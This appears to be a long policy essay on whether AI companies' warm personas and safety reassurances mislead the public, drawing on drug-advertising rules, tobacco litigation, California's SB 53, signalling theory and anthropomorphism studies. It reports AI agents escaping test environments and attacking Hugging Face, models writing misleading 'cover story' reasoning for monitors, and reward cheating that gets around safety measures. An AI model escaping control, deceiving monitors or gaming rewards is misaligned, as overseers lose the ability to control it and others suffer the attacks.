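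Experiments can test that, and FDA researchers run them. In *Testimonials and Informational Videos on Branded Prescription Drug Websites* (2018), Sullivan, O'Donoghue and colleagues randomly assigned 2,125 people with acid reflux or high blood pressure to one of ten websites for made-up drugs. The websites differed in the type of video they showed and in whether it mentioned risks. Participants then answered questions about what they knew about the drug and what they thought of it. A regulator could use the same method to test whether a chatbot's warmth makes its warnings less effective.

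In July 2026 the FDA sent untitled letters, which are milder than formal warning letters, to two drug companies over misleading emails and a television advertisement, according to RAPS's *FDA issues untitled letters to Sanofi and Viatris for false advertising*. Life Science Leader's *Beyond The Fine Print* reports that this year's letters show the agency increasingly scrutinizing the overall impression an advertisement makes on consumers. In a letter reported in December, the FDA objected to a morning television segment in which the gymnast Simone Biles discussed her use of a skin drug and its benefits without mentioning the risks, according to RAPS's *FDA hands Arcutis an untitled letter for Good Morning America segment*.

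The FDA plans to end adequate provision, the arrangement that lets broadcast drug advertisers give only the major risks if they tell viewers where to find the rest. Experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts: Ending adequate provision would shut down prescription drug ads* said the change could amount to a ban, because a full account of a drug's safety would make broadcast advertisements too expensive. They also said many consumers would find the longer advertisements hard to follow. Public Citizen asked the FDA in July 2026 for an outright ban, arguing that better regulation couldn't fix the harm.

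AI companies could not simply adopt the major statement, because no regulator has approved a list of AI's risks. The broadcast rule is still a useful model, because it lets sellers make their ads as charming as they like as long as they don't obscure the warning.

### "Light" cigarettes

Tobacco companies sold "light" cigarettes to smokers who worried about their health. Laboratory machines measured less tar in the smoke, largely because tiny holes in the filter let in air. But smokers covered the holes with their fingers or lips, took deeper puffs or smoked more cigarettes, so they inhaled about as much tar as before.

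In August 2006 the federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* that the major American tobacco companies had defrauded the public for decades. Relying heavily on their internal documents, she found that the companies knew smokers compensated in these ways, but promoted light brands as less harmful so that worried smokers would switch instead of quitting. She banned "light," "low tar," "mild" and similar words, and an appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009. Congress banned such descriptors that year, as the European Union had in 2003.

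Companies then needed other ways to tell their brands apart, and many used color. Marlboro Lights, for example, became Marlboro Gold. Smokers who had bought the light version for its supposed safety could still recognize it by its pale packaging. If a government banned AI companies from calling their products "safe," the companies could likewise keep the products' soft colors and gentle voice.

The cigarette case differs from AI because smoking had already been proven to kill, and the companies' own documents showed that they knew this and told customers something different. An AI company that tells people not to worry may sincerely hold one of several views that informed experts defend. "Light" also implied something about the cigarette that scientists could test, whereas a chatbot's friendly manner doesn't imply anything so specific. The precedent would apply to an AI company whose staff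 privately thought its models were dangerous while its marketers designed a persona to keep customers from noticing, though proving this would require the company's internal documents.

### False statements about catastrophe

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is the first American law aimed at what advanced AI developers say about catastrophic risk. California enacted the law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers may not make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it and tell the truth about whether they do.

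The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with certain weapons, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A company that misled people about mass unemployment would not break this rule, though jobs are one of the public's main worries.

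SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. This protects opinions on contested questions better than careless assurances about facts. If an executive says that the chance of AI causing human extinction is below 1%, the statement is probably reasonable because superforecasters agree, even though AI experts have given a higher figure. But if one of the company's models gets out of its test environment and a month later the executive says that its models can't do that, the exemption would not cover the statement, even if the executive believed it, because it was no longer reasonable.

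A violation costs a large developer at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest such company. Only the state's attorney general can sue. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, late amendments added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

One provision bars developers from punishing employees who handle serious safety risks for telling the attorney general that the company has broken the law, including the ban on misleading statements. An employee could therefore report a public assurance that they knew contradicted internal test results. Such reports could expose the kind of contradiction that the tobacco documents revealed, without a decades-long wait for a court to release the files.

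A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the ban would lead companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, since anything they said might later count as misleading. Large developers can't stay completely silent, because they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments each time they release a new frontier model. But the objection has force for interviews and advertisements, which are voluntary. A cautious lawyer would rather approve a film that makes no claims than a frank interview with the chief executive, so the ban may push companies to create a mood instead of making an argument.

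Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law, SB 53, did not cover the OpenAI incident of July 2026. The law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, called this omission a mistake. Most of the incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and a break-in at another company can be serious without reaching that level. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, has also accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, describes this as a possible violation of SB 53.

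Supporters expect the law to help mainly by producing evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. The report discloses that some contributors have since joined AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Government checks would partly answer the objection that companies are judging themselves, but the state can verify only what a company claims, not how comforting the claim sounds.

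New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies the ban and the good-faith exemption almost word for word. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Private citizens can't sue under the act. In November the state's attorney general, Letitia James, created a unit to enforce it, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

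Congress could still override both laws. StateScoop describes a proposal to replace state AI rules with federal ones, but it was only a discussion draft in November. In December, CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reported that California's attorney general and a state senator had proposed a bill to slow AI development. That bill would address the danger directly instead of regulating what companies say about it.

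### California sues OpenAI over its assurances

In mid-November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face. Much of the case concerns OpenAI's reassurances to the public. According to the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI repeatedly told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. The state says these statements misled customers and the public.

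The complaint alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped the test environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

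The complaint's heading cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance that are much older than SB 53. Under the unfair competition law, a business practice can count as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if nobody meant to lie. OpenAI could argue that the precautions it described were real but failed. The state would answer that the company kept promising close oversight after it had reason to know better. This resembles the British government's mistake over beef, since an honest belief in precautions doesn't help if nobody checks that they work.

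If California wins, AI companies will have a strong reason to qualify their safety claims, but not to change how their products talk. The state is challenging claims about monitoring and containment, which a court can compare with what happened. The same approach would work against any developer, including Anthropic, whose models also got into other people's systems. A state would need to find a specific assurance from the company that the facts contradicted.

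### Deception and manipulation

The main American rule for sellers in general is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, including those of AI companies. Under a 1983 policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, in a way that matters to their decisions about a product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive anyone. In 2024, it acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like one.

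A picture can also deceive, even when nobody says anything false. In 1970 the FTC acted against the Campbell Soup Company over advertisements in which marbles at the bottom of the bowl pushed the vegetables to the surface, making the soup look fuller than it was. The picture gave viewers a specific belief about the soup that the FTC could check by taking out the marbles. A pleasant film about AI, however, may change how viewers feel without giving them a belief that anyone could check.

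The FTC's test also concerns people as consumers. The ban protects someone's decision to buy a ChatGPT subscription from being swayed by a false safety claim. But an existing subscriber who watches a soothing film and then stops caring about AI regulation has changed their mind as a citizen. Consumer law barely addresses that kind of change, which is the one critics of reassurance worry about most.

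European law comes closer to the philosophers' idea of manipulation. The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to 7% of their worldwide annual revenue. It covers techniques that distort behavior as well as those intended to, so a company can't escape the ban just by denying intent.

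The other conditions are hard to meet. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that exploited a lonely user's attachment to talk him out of seeing a doctor might meet them all, but one whose warmth made millions of people slightly less worried about AI probably would not. Nobody could show which decisions had changed or what harm had followed.

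The Act also requires developers to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. Under the Act's timetable, this duty has applied since August 2026. It protects people who might mistake a chatbot for a human, but most users of ChatGPT or Claude already know they are talking to a machine. It would not have stopped ChatGPT's voice from telling Selinger that they were friends, and it doesn't require a company to disclose how dangerous the machine might be.

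### A warm film with no claims in it

Suppose a large AI developer broadcasts a 30-second film in which a grandfather and a child bake bread with help from a chatbot. The film has golden light and piano music, ends with the company's name, and says nothing about safety. Internal documents show that the company commissioned the film to make people less worried about AI.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach the film? | What would bring the film within reach? |
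|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug advertising rule | In force | No, it covers only drugs | An equivalent rule for AI |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No, the film makes no statement about catastrophic risk | A false line such as "our models never escape our control" |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | No, for the same reason | The same false line |
| FTC ban on deception | In force | Very unlikely | Pictures that implied something false about the product |
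| California's unfair competition law | In force | Very unlikely | A safety assurance likely to deceive the public |
| EU ban on manipulative AI | In force | No, an ordinary film isn't an AI system | A chatbot that used manipulative techniques and caused significant harm |
| EU duty to disclose AI | In force | No, viewers aren't talking to a machine | A chatbot that left its users thinking it was human |

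The company's motive hardly matters under the laws in the table. According to Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation, the hidden aim makes such a film wrong, but these laws mostly require a false claim or a harmful effect. The internal papers would help a prosecutor only if the film had also claimed or implied something untrue.

Adding one false sentence would change the legal result more than doubling the music. This is a sensible way to write a law, because courts are much better at checking statements against facts than at judging how frightened music should leave people. But a company can obey every rule in the table and still set out to lower public concern below the level the evidence supports.

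### The free-speech objection

To close this gap, a legislature would have to regulate tone, and in the United States the First Amendment limits its power to do that. Governments may ban misleading advertising. But under the Supreme Court's 1980 decision in *Central Hudson*, a government that restricts truthful advertising of a lawful product must show that the restriction directly advances a substantial interest and limits no more speech than necessary. Courts would probably strike down a ban on warm AI advertisements, if only because nobody has shown that friendly design lowers public concern.

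Courts have protected pictures in advertisements as well as words. In *Zauderer* (1985), Ohio had disciplined a lawyer whose newspaper advertisement included an accurate drawing of a contraceptive device that had injured women. The state argued that illustrations could manipulate people in ways that were hard to police, but the Supreme Court held that it couldn't ban them on that suspicion alone. In 2012 a federal appeals court rejected a rule that would have limited most tobacco advertising to black text on a white background. If Congress can't impose that rule on tobacco companies, it probably can't impose a similar one on AI companies, whose products also do people a lot of good.

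This protection is justified in principle as well as by precedent, because a government that decided which tone suited AI would first have to decide how dangerous AI is. The Trump administration wants people to associate AI with limitless opportunities, while California wants to slow it down, and neither should be able to make every company's advertisements reflect its view. A power to punish companies for making AI sound too safe could easily become a power to punish anyone who makes it sound too dangerous, including campaigners and developers who issue warnings.

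The objection is weaker against rules that make companies add information. *Zauderer* also allowed governments to make advertisers disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, as long as the duty isn't unjustified or too burdensome. Drug makers' lists of side effects fit that description fairly well, but a compulsory statement that AI might wipe out humanity would not, because experts dispute it.

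Advertising that sells no product is even harder to regulate. A film that argues for AI as a whole, such as one from Build American AI, looks more like political speech than commercial speech, and American courts protect political speech most strongly. A company therefore has more legal freedom when it tries to change what people think about AI in general than when it makes claims about its own product. Critics of reassurance would like the opposite, but to get it they would have to give up the same protection for their own campaigns.

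A chatbot's persona might be easier to regulate than a film, because a court could treat the persona as part of a product's design. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death to proceed. The judge said she was not yet prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. That was an early ruling in one case, and other courts may disagree. Even if they follow it, a legislature would still need evidence that a particular persona harms people.

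A safer way for legislators to inform the public is to require AI companies to publish facts that nobody can reasonably call opinion, such as the number of times a company lost control of its models during testing. California says it learned OpenAI's figure from the company during an investigation. A law could make every large developer publish its own figure each year, counted in the same way, while leaving developers free to choose how they present themselves.

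## What a friendly product tells people about what AI can do

Someone who has used a chatbot for a year and found it polite and helpful has learned a good deal about that product, but it isn't obvious how much they have learned about the dangers of AI. Economists have worked out when a seller's behavior gives buyers information, and by their standard a friendly manner is very poor evidence of safety. A yearly count of the times a company lost control of its models would give people information they can't get by chatting with one.

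### Signals that cost something

An employer can't see how productive an applicant will be, but can see whether the applicant has a degree. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed how a degree could be informative even if students learned nothing useful. In his example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, and education costs the less productive workers twice as much. Suppose an employer pays 2 to anyone with a degree and 1 to everyone else, and a degree costs the less productive workers 1.5 and the more productive workers 0.75. The less productive workers would spend 1.5 to earn an extra 1, so they don't get the degree. The more productive workers would spend only 0.75 to earn the same extra 1, so they do, and the employer can tell the two groups apart.

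If the degree costs everyone 0.75, all the workers get one, and the employer learns nothing from it. Economists call this pooling, because good and bad types look alike. Spence's condition for avoiding pooling is that the signal must cost less for people who have the quality than for people who lack it. A Super Bowl advertisement is expensive, but it costs a careless AI developer as much as a careful one, so it is no evidence of care.

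A warm persona fails the same condition, because a developer can make a dangerous system sound pleasant about as easily as a safe one. Spence adds that a characteristic may be a signal for some jobs and not for others. A charming chatbot may be good evidence that its maker employs skilled designers. That matters to someone choosing a subscription, but not to someone wondering whether AI will get out of control.

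A company can also just tell people how dangerous its systems are. Economists call a statement cheap talk if it takes no money or effort to make, doesn't bind the speaker and can't be checked. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still be informative, and more so when the speaker and the listener want similar things. But the speaker will reveal only a range in which the truth lies.

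Suppose the danger of a new model could be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The company that makes it knows the number and wants public concern to be 10 points lower. People wouldn't trust an exact figure from the company, because they would expect it to understate the danger. But the company can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 70. People who hear "below 70" will estimate 35, the middle of that range, and people who hear "above 70" will estimate 85. If the true figure is 80, the company would like concern to be 70, which is closer to 85 than to 35, so it truthfully says "above 70". If the true figure is 60, it would like concern to be 50, which is closer to 35, so it truthfully says "below 70".

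If the company wanted concern to be 25 points too low, no dividing line would work and people would learn nothing from its statements. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call this babbling and compare it to pooling. So people have some reason to believe a rough warning from a company that would prefer them to be a little calmer, but much less reason to believe its precise reassurances.

### Friendliness compared with an outside test

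Suppose 200 of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous, and 95% of the safe systems and 95% of the dangerous ones seem friendly. Suppose also that independent testers examine all 1,000, and 90% of the safe systems and 30% of the dangerous ones pass.

| What people observe | Safe systems | Dangerous systems | Chance that such a system is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| It seems friendly | 760 | 190 | 20% |
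| It passes the outside test | 720 | 60 | About 8% |
| It fails the outside test | 80 | 140 | About 64% |

Friendliness is equally common among safe and dangerous systems, so a user who meets a friendly system should still think there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous. This would be true even if 99% of each group were friendly. The test is far more useful, even though some dangerous systems pass it and some safe ones fail.

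The test stays useful only as long as dangerous systems struggle to pass it. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the most advanced internal models had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or writing misleading "cover story" reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. If dangerous systems learned to recognize the test and 60% of them passed, a pass would lower the chance of danger only to 14%. If 90% passed, a pass would leave it at 20%, and the test would be no more informative than a pleasant voice. Repeating the test wouldn't help much, because a dangerous system that had passed once could probably pass again.

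### Elisha Otis cuts the rope

In 1854 the engineer Elisha Otis showed a freight hoist at the Crystal Palace, an exhibition hall in New York. Hoists of the time often broke loose from their ropes and killed or injured the people aboard. According to American Heritage's *All Safe, Gentlemen, All Safe!* (2025), Otis attached the rope to a large wagon spring. If the rope broke, the spring straightened and forced two iron teeth into notches in the guide rails, so the platform dropped only an inch or two. To prove that this worked, he rode the platform high above the crowd and had the rope cut.

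Later storytellers added to this account. The historian Lee Gray, in Elevator World's *Elisha Otis' "Improved Elevator"*, found a newspaper report from May 1854 that confirms the rope-cutting, but no evidence that Otis shouted "All safe, gentlemen, all safe" or that the showman P.T. Barnum paid him. Otis could have shouted those words whether or not his brake worked, but the ride was good evidence that it did, because with a faulty brake he would have fallen about thirty feet in front of paying visitors.

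Other public tests did go wrong. In 1879 experimenters at the Parker House hotel in Boston dropped an elevator onto a cushion of trapped air but forgot to let some of the air escape. The pressure blew the doors off the shaft, and all eight people aboard were injured. The builders of New York's Woolworth Building, completed in 1913, more cautiously put only a glass of water in the elevator for their demonstration, and the building's publicity men announced that none of it had spilled. That was weaker evidence than Otis's ride, since nobody's safety depended on the result and the people reporting it were paid to promote the building.

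Even if Otis had cut the rope a thousand times in 1854, his test would also have missed a problem that arose only with faster elevators. His brake worked well on a slow platform, but later elevators traveled at several hundred feet a minute, and stopping one so abruptly would have hurt the passengers. In 1878 his son Charles invented a brake that slowed a falling car gradually.

An AI developer could do something similar to what Otis did by letting independent experts attack its newest model and promising in advance to publish whatever they find. A developer with something to hide would have much more to lose from this than one without, but a good result would apply only to the model the experts attacked.

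### The toddler and the travel executive

A persona can mislead people about a system's abilities as well as its safety. A cozy, modest character may make a powerful system seem too simple to do harm, and one that appears to have feelings may make a system seem to understand people better than it does.

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when designers compare a chatbot to a familiar kind of person. Participants planned a trip with what they thought was a bot. The researchers told some participants that the bot was modeled after a character of low competence, such as a toddler, and others that it was modeled after a highly competent one, such as a "shrewd travel executive." The bot was actually a human who didn't know which description each participant had seen, so the description didn't affect the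 quality of the help.

Before the conversation, people who had read a low-competence description of the bot expected its usability to be 2.41 out of 5, compared with 3.10 for people who had read a high-competence description. Afterward, the low-competence group rated its usability higher, at 4.02 versus 3.58. They were also more willing to keep using the bot (4.25 versus 3.42), presumably because it had exceeded their expectations and disappointed the other group.

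But a company that describes its system as a toddler may struggle to attract users. In another experiment, people choosing a system to try were drawn to descriptions that sounded warm and competent. A company therefore has a commercial reason to boast when it is looking for new users and to be modest once it has them, regardless of what the system can actually do.

Stanford HAI's *How to Build a Likable Chatbot* (2021), a summary by one of the researchers, applies the findings to two Microsoft chatbots. Microsoft built them with the same techniques but presented Xiaoice as a sympathetic listener and Tay as a brash internet personality. Xiaoice attracted millions of users, while Tay attracted so much abuse that Microsoft withdrew it. The descriptions may have contributed to this difference, but the comparison is weak evidence because Xiaoice was for Chinese speakers and Tay for English speakers.

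The toddler description did no lasting harm in the experiment, because people found out within minutes how capable the bot was. But using a product corrects only the impressions that use tests. Planning a vacation with an AI system doesn't reveal whether it could break into a company's servers, so a modest persona might leave someone with a false idea of that ability for years. The experiment doesn't show that this happens. It covered usefulness rather than danger, its main part had only 140 participants, and it took place before ChatGPT existed.

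### When a chatbot seems to have a mind

Newer experiments show how human-like descriptions can overstate what AI is. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed some Americans one of three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions. Others saw no video. The 470 participants then rated how far language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

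The five-minute companion video changed what people believed about the models, although the models themselves hadn't changed. People who had watched it gave an average rating of 2.76 out of 7, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. For emotional capacities alone, the averages were 2.15 and 1.62, so most viewers probably still doubted that the models felt much.

People trusted language models' answers most after watching the tool video (4.77 out of 7) and least after watching the companion video (4.31). People who watched the machine video also felt more positive about the models than people who watched no video. If advertisements work the same way, a company that wanted to calm people would do better to present AI as an ordinary tool, as the Eameses did for IBM, than as a friend.

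A more comforting description doesn't have to make people careless. In a second experiment, with 604 participants, the machine video made people less likely to accept self-contradictory answers. That video explained how language models produce text, which may have helped viewers notice mistakes.

Human-like design is honest only if the machine has the abilities the design suggests. A chatbot can honestly say "I remember you mentioned your sister" if it has kept notes from earlier conversations, but "I was worried about you" is much harder to justify. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) reports Bakir and colleagues' view that imitated empathy can become deceptive when it invites people to treat it as real concern. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) warns that people who discuss their health or sexuality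 with a chatbot may expect empathy that they can't depend on it to provide. It recommends interfaces that avoid looking human.

People can make this kind of mistake even when developers don't intend it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* compares it to seeing faces in random shapes. People readily sense a mind behind fluent, responsive sentences. A developer who knows this and makes a product sigh or declare affection has less excuse than one whose product only writes well.

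A design can also be dishonest by hiding an ability. A chat window suggests conversation, but the system behind it may also be able to write and run programs or operate a computer. The same friendly persona can therefore cause two opposite errors. A user may believe that a chatbot cares about her, when it may not, and that something so friendly could not break into a computer, when models from the same companies have done so. Critics of humanwashing worry about both errors. Toning down the chatbot's declarations of affection would correct the first, but correcting the second would require telling users about the break-ins.

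### Does good behavior today say anything about the next model?

Months of good behavior are better evidence than a friendly tone, because users would soon notice if a chatbot often gave cruel or reckless answers. Zack M. Davis, who writes about AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), argued in 2026 that good behavior also decides whether the public opposes AI. He doesn't expect a philosophical argument that the next model might be the dangerous one to turn people against a model that writes their code and tells their children bedtime stories, especially since the warning is always about the next model.

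Davis doesn't think this makes the products safe. He accepts that the philosophers may turn out to be right, and he describes himself as terrified. But he argues that it is hard to argue against success even when it proves nothing, and that abstract arguments have done worse than track records. He expects people to go on thinking this way until something happens, such as a disaster, mass unrest or convincing proof that a model has been plotting against its developers.

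This seems half right as a prediction about public opinion. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, even though many of them use it, so helpful products haven't persuaded them that all is well. But most people in the September 2026 poll wanted to slow AI down, not stop it, which is about as far as Davis would expect them to go. He also wrote before the July 2026 break-ins, which may have been a small version of the change he had in mind.

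If Davis is right, usefulness reassures people more than any persona does, and nobody can reasonably blame a company for making its product useful. But a useful product justifies only limited reassurance. Statisticians have a rough rule that if something goes right *n* times in a row, its failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. So a user who has had 1,000 good conversations in a row can be fairly confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 similar ones will go badly. This evidence applies only to the same system doing the same kind of thing, so it doesn't cover next year's model, or today's model once somebody gives it control of a company's network.

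Good behavior now is evidence about later models only if bad training methods would already have caused visible trouble. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that today's methods will keep working on much stronger systems. If methods that will fail later would produce equally pleasant models today, then pleasant models are no evidence, and the estimate should stay at 50%. But suppose methods that will fail later would have caused serious trouble by now half of the time, and sound methods only 5% of the time. A clean record would then raise the estimate to about 66%.

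However, OpenAI and Anthropic models did get into other people's systems. If those incidents count as serious trouble, the 50% falls to about 9% under the same assumptions. An optimist can answer that even sound methods will produce some alarming accidents. If they would do so 40% of the time, the figure falls only to about 44%. Much of the disagreement about the July incidents is about how likely sound methods are to produce such accidents, and a chatbot's politeness doesn't help anyone estimate that.

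Anthropic tries to give Claude a general character rather than a long list of rules, on the theory that a model with good values will apply them in situations nobody foresaw. If the theory is correct, a model's kindness in difficult and unfamiliar conversations is some evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

But a weak system may also behave well because it can't do much harm, or because people catch it when it tries. Neither reason would apply to a much stronger system. A researcher told Mills that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully," and that many existing safety methods would then stop working. Otis's brake had the same problem, since it was reliable at the only speed anyone had tested.

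### The models the public doesn't meet

AI companies are often already running their next model internally. Mills cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. An unreleased model was also responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. People who judge AI by the chatbot on their phone are therefore judging a weaker model than the ones these companies already have.

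According to Mills's sources, many employees no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think researchers will solve the problem, while others say the companies should stop training new models entirely. The sources blame part of the problem on reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error to earn rewards. More capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards, and this cheating can include getting around safety measures.

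Anonymous accounts like these call for some caution. The article doesn't say what share of employees have such fears, and the most frightened may be the most willing to talk to a reporter. But many AI company employees own stock and would probably lose money if their employers stopped releasing models. The anonymous employees said that executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks and might put profits first, which a company wouldn't want its staff to tell a journalist.

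The companies didn't deny there was a problem. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said "the hardest safety work is still ahead" and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. That is a fair point, since the model that attacked Hugging Face had not been released.

Specialists can learn about many of these risks from system cards, the technical documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model and what they found. Developers deserve credit for publishing them, but someone can use a chatbot every day without hearing that its system card exists. OpenAI judged that its unreleased Astra model posed critical cybersecurity risks, and nobody could have guessed that from ChatGPT's friendly manner. The company hadn't lied to anyone, but people who read technical reports had a very different picture of AI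 from people who only used the product.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Some of the most direct warnings about AI's dangers come from the people who sell it. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said that the most advanced American models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that experts, analysts and former government evaluators said the companies appeared to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. The midterm elections were approaching, and both companies hoped to sell shares to the public. President Trump had already dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a hoax designed to help China.

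The suspicion is reasonable when applied to speeches. Calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power, which may appeal to investors. A careless developer could give the same speech at the United Nations as a careful one, so the speech alone doesn't show whether the company is careful. It is also unclear whether these companies would prefer the public to be calmer or more alarmed, and on Crawford and Sobel's reasoning, listeners can't correct for a speaker's bias unless they know its direction.

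The companies' actions are better evidence. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models, and Anthropic says it delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. Every company loses time and money by pausing, but one that truly fears its model also gets something it wants, so it loses less overall. This comes close to Spence's condition. The evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenAI paused after its models had attacked another company, and an executive worried only about lawsuits might have done the same.

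Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, gave up more to express his opinion of AI. He quit one of the world's most valuable start-ups that September with a public post calling for a pause in development, so that "superhuman" systems wouldn't escape their makers' control. ABC News reports that the companies then treated his post as an opportunity to highlight their own safety efforts. Doing so required very little sacrifice from them.

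A warning can serve the speaker's interests and still be true. A roofer who says a roof is about to leak wants the job, but the sensible response is to look at the roof. Settling whether AI is dangerous would take much the same evidence as settling whether the warnings are exaggerated, and AI companies hold most of it.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, says that talk of human extinction puts AI companies in a more comfortable position because it draws attention away from data centers, uncontrolled hacking incidents, mass surveillance and the use of AI in war. Her complaint would stand even if every warning were sincere, because a frightening speech can leave out as much as a soothing film. Someone who heard only the speeches might worry a great deal about AI and still know nothing about the systems that, as Shoker points out, armies already use to kill people.

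### Disclosures that would make a friendly product candid

A company's statements become much more informative when it can keep quiet but can't lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* calls this verifiable disclosure, in contrast to cheap talk. Suppose independent auditors have given four developers safety scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30, and each developer can either publish its real score or stay silent. If all stay silent, people will assume that each has the average score, 60, so the developer with 90 publishes. The average of the others is now 50, so the developer with 70 publishes too. That leaves an average of 40, so the developer with 50 also publishes, and people can infer that the remaining developer scored 30.

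This works only if people know that the scores exist. If a company tests a model privately and dislikes the result, nobody will find its silence suspicious. A developer that wanted people to believe its good results could announce each important test in advance, name the outsiders who would run it, and commit to publishing the outcome by a certain date. Spence noted that people who expect to return to the same market can invest in a reputation for accurate reporting. AI developers release models often enough to build or lose such a reputation.

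Disclosures would help most if they covered what a friendly chatbot doesn't show its users. A company could state in plain language what testers got the model to do, including anything that would surprise someone who used it only for recipes. It could say whether the model seemed to recognize that it was being tested, since that affects how far the results can be trusted. The company could also say whether it was running stronger models internally and whether it had ever lost control of them.

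The chatbot itself should give the same account of what it can do as its system card. If a user asks whether it could hack into a company, it can answer as warmly as its developer likes, provided the answer matches the card. Outsiders could easily check this by asking the chatbot about ten findings from the card, including the worst ones, and counting how many it reported correctly. The developer would have to supply the chatbot with the card, because the card is written after the model is trained, but that is a minor technical job.

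Most people will never ask about the risks of AI, so the best time to tell them about a risk is when they are about to take it. For example, before a user lets a chatbot operate their computer, the screen could show one sentence about what similar models have done with that kind of access, and offer a more limited setting. The user would then have a specific decision to make, and the chatbot could stay as friendly as before.
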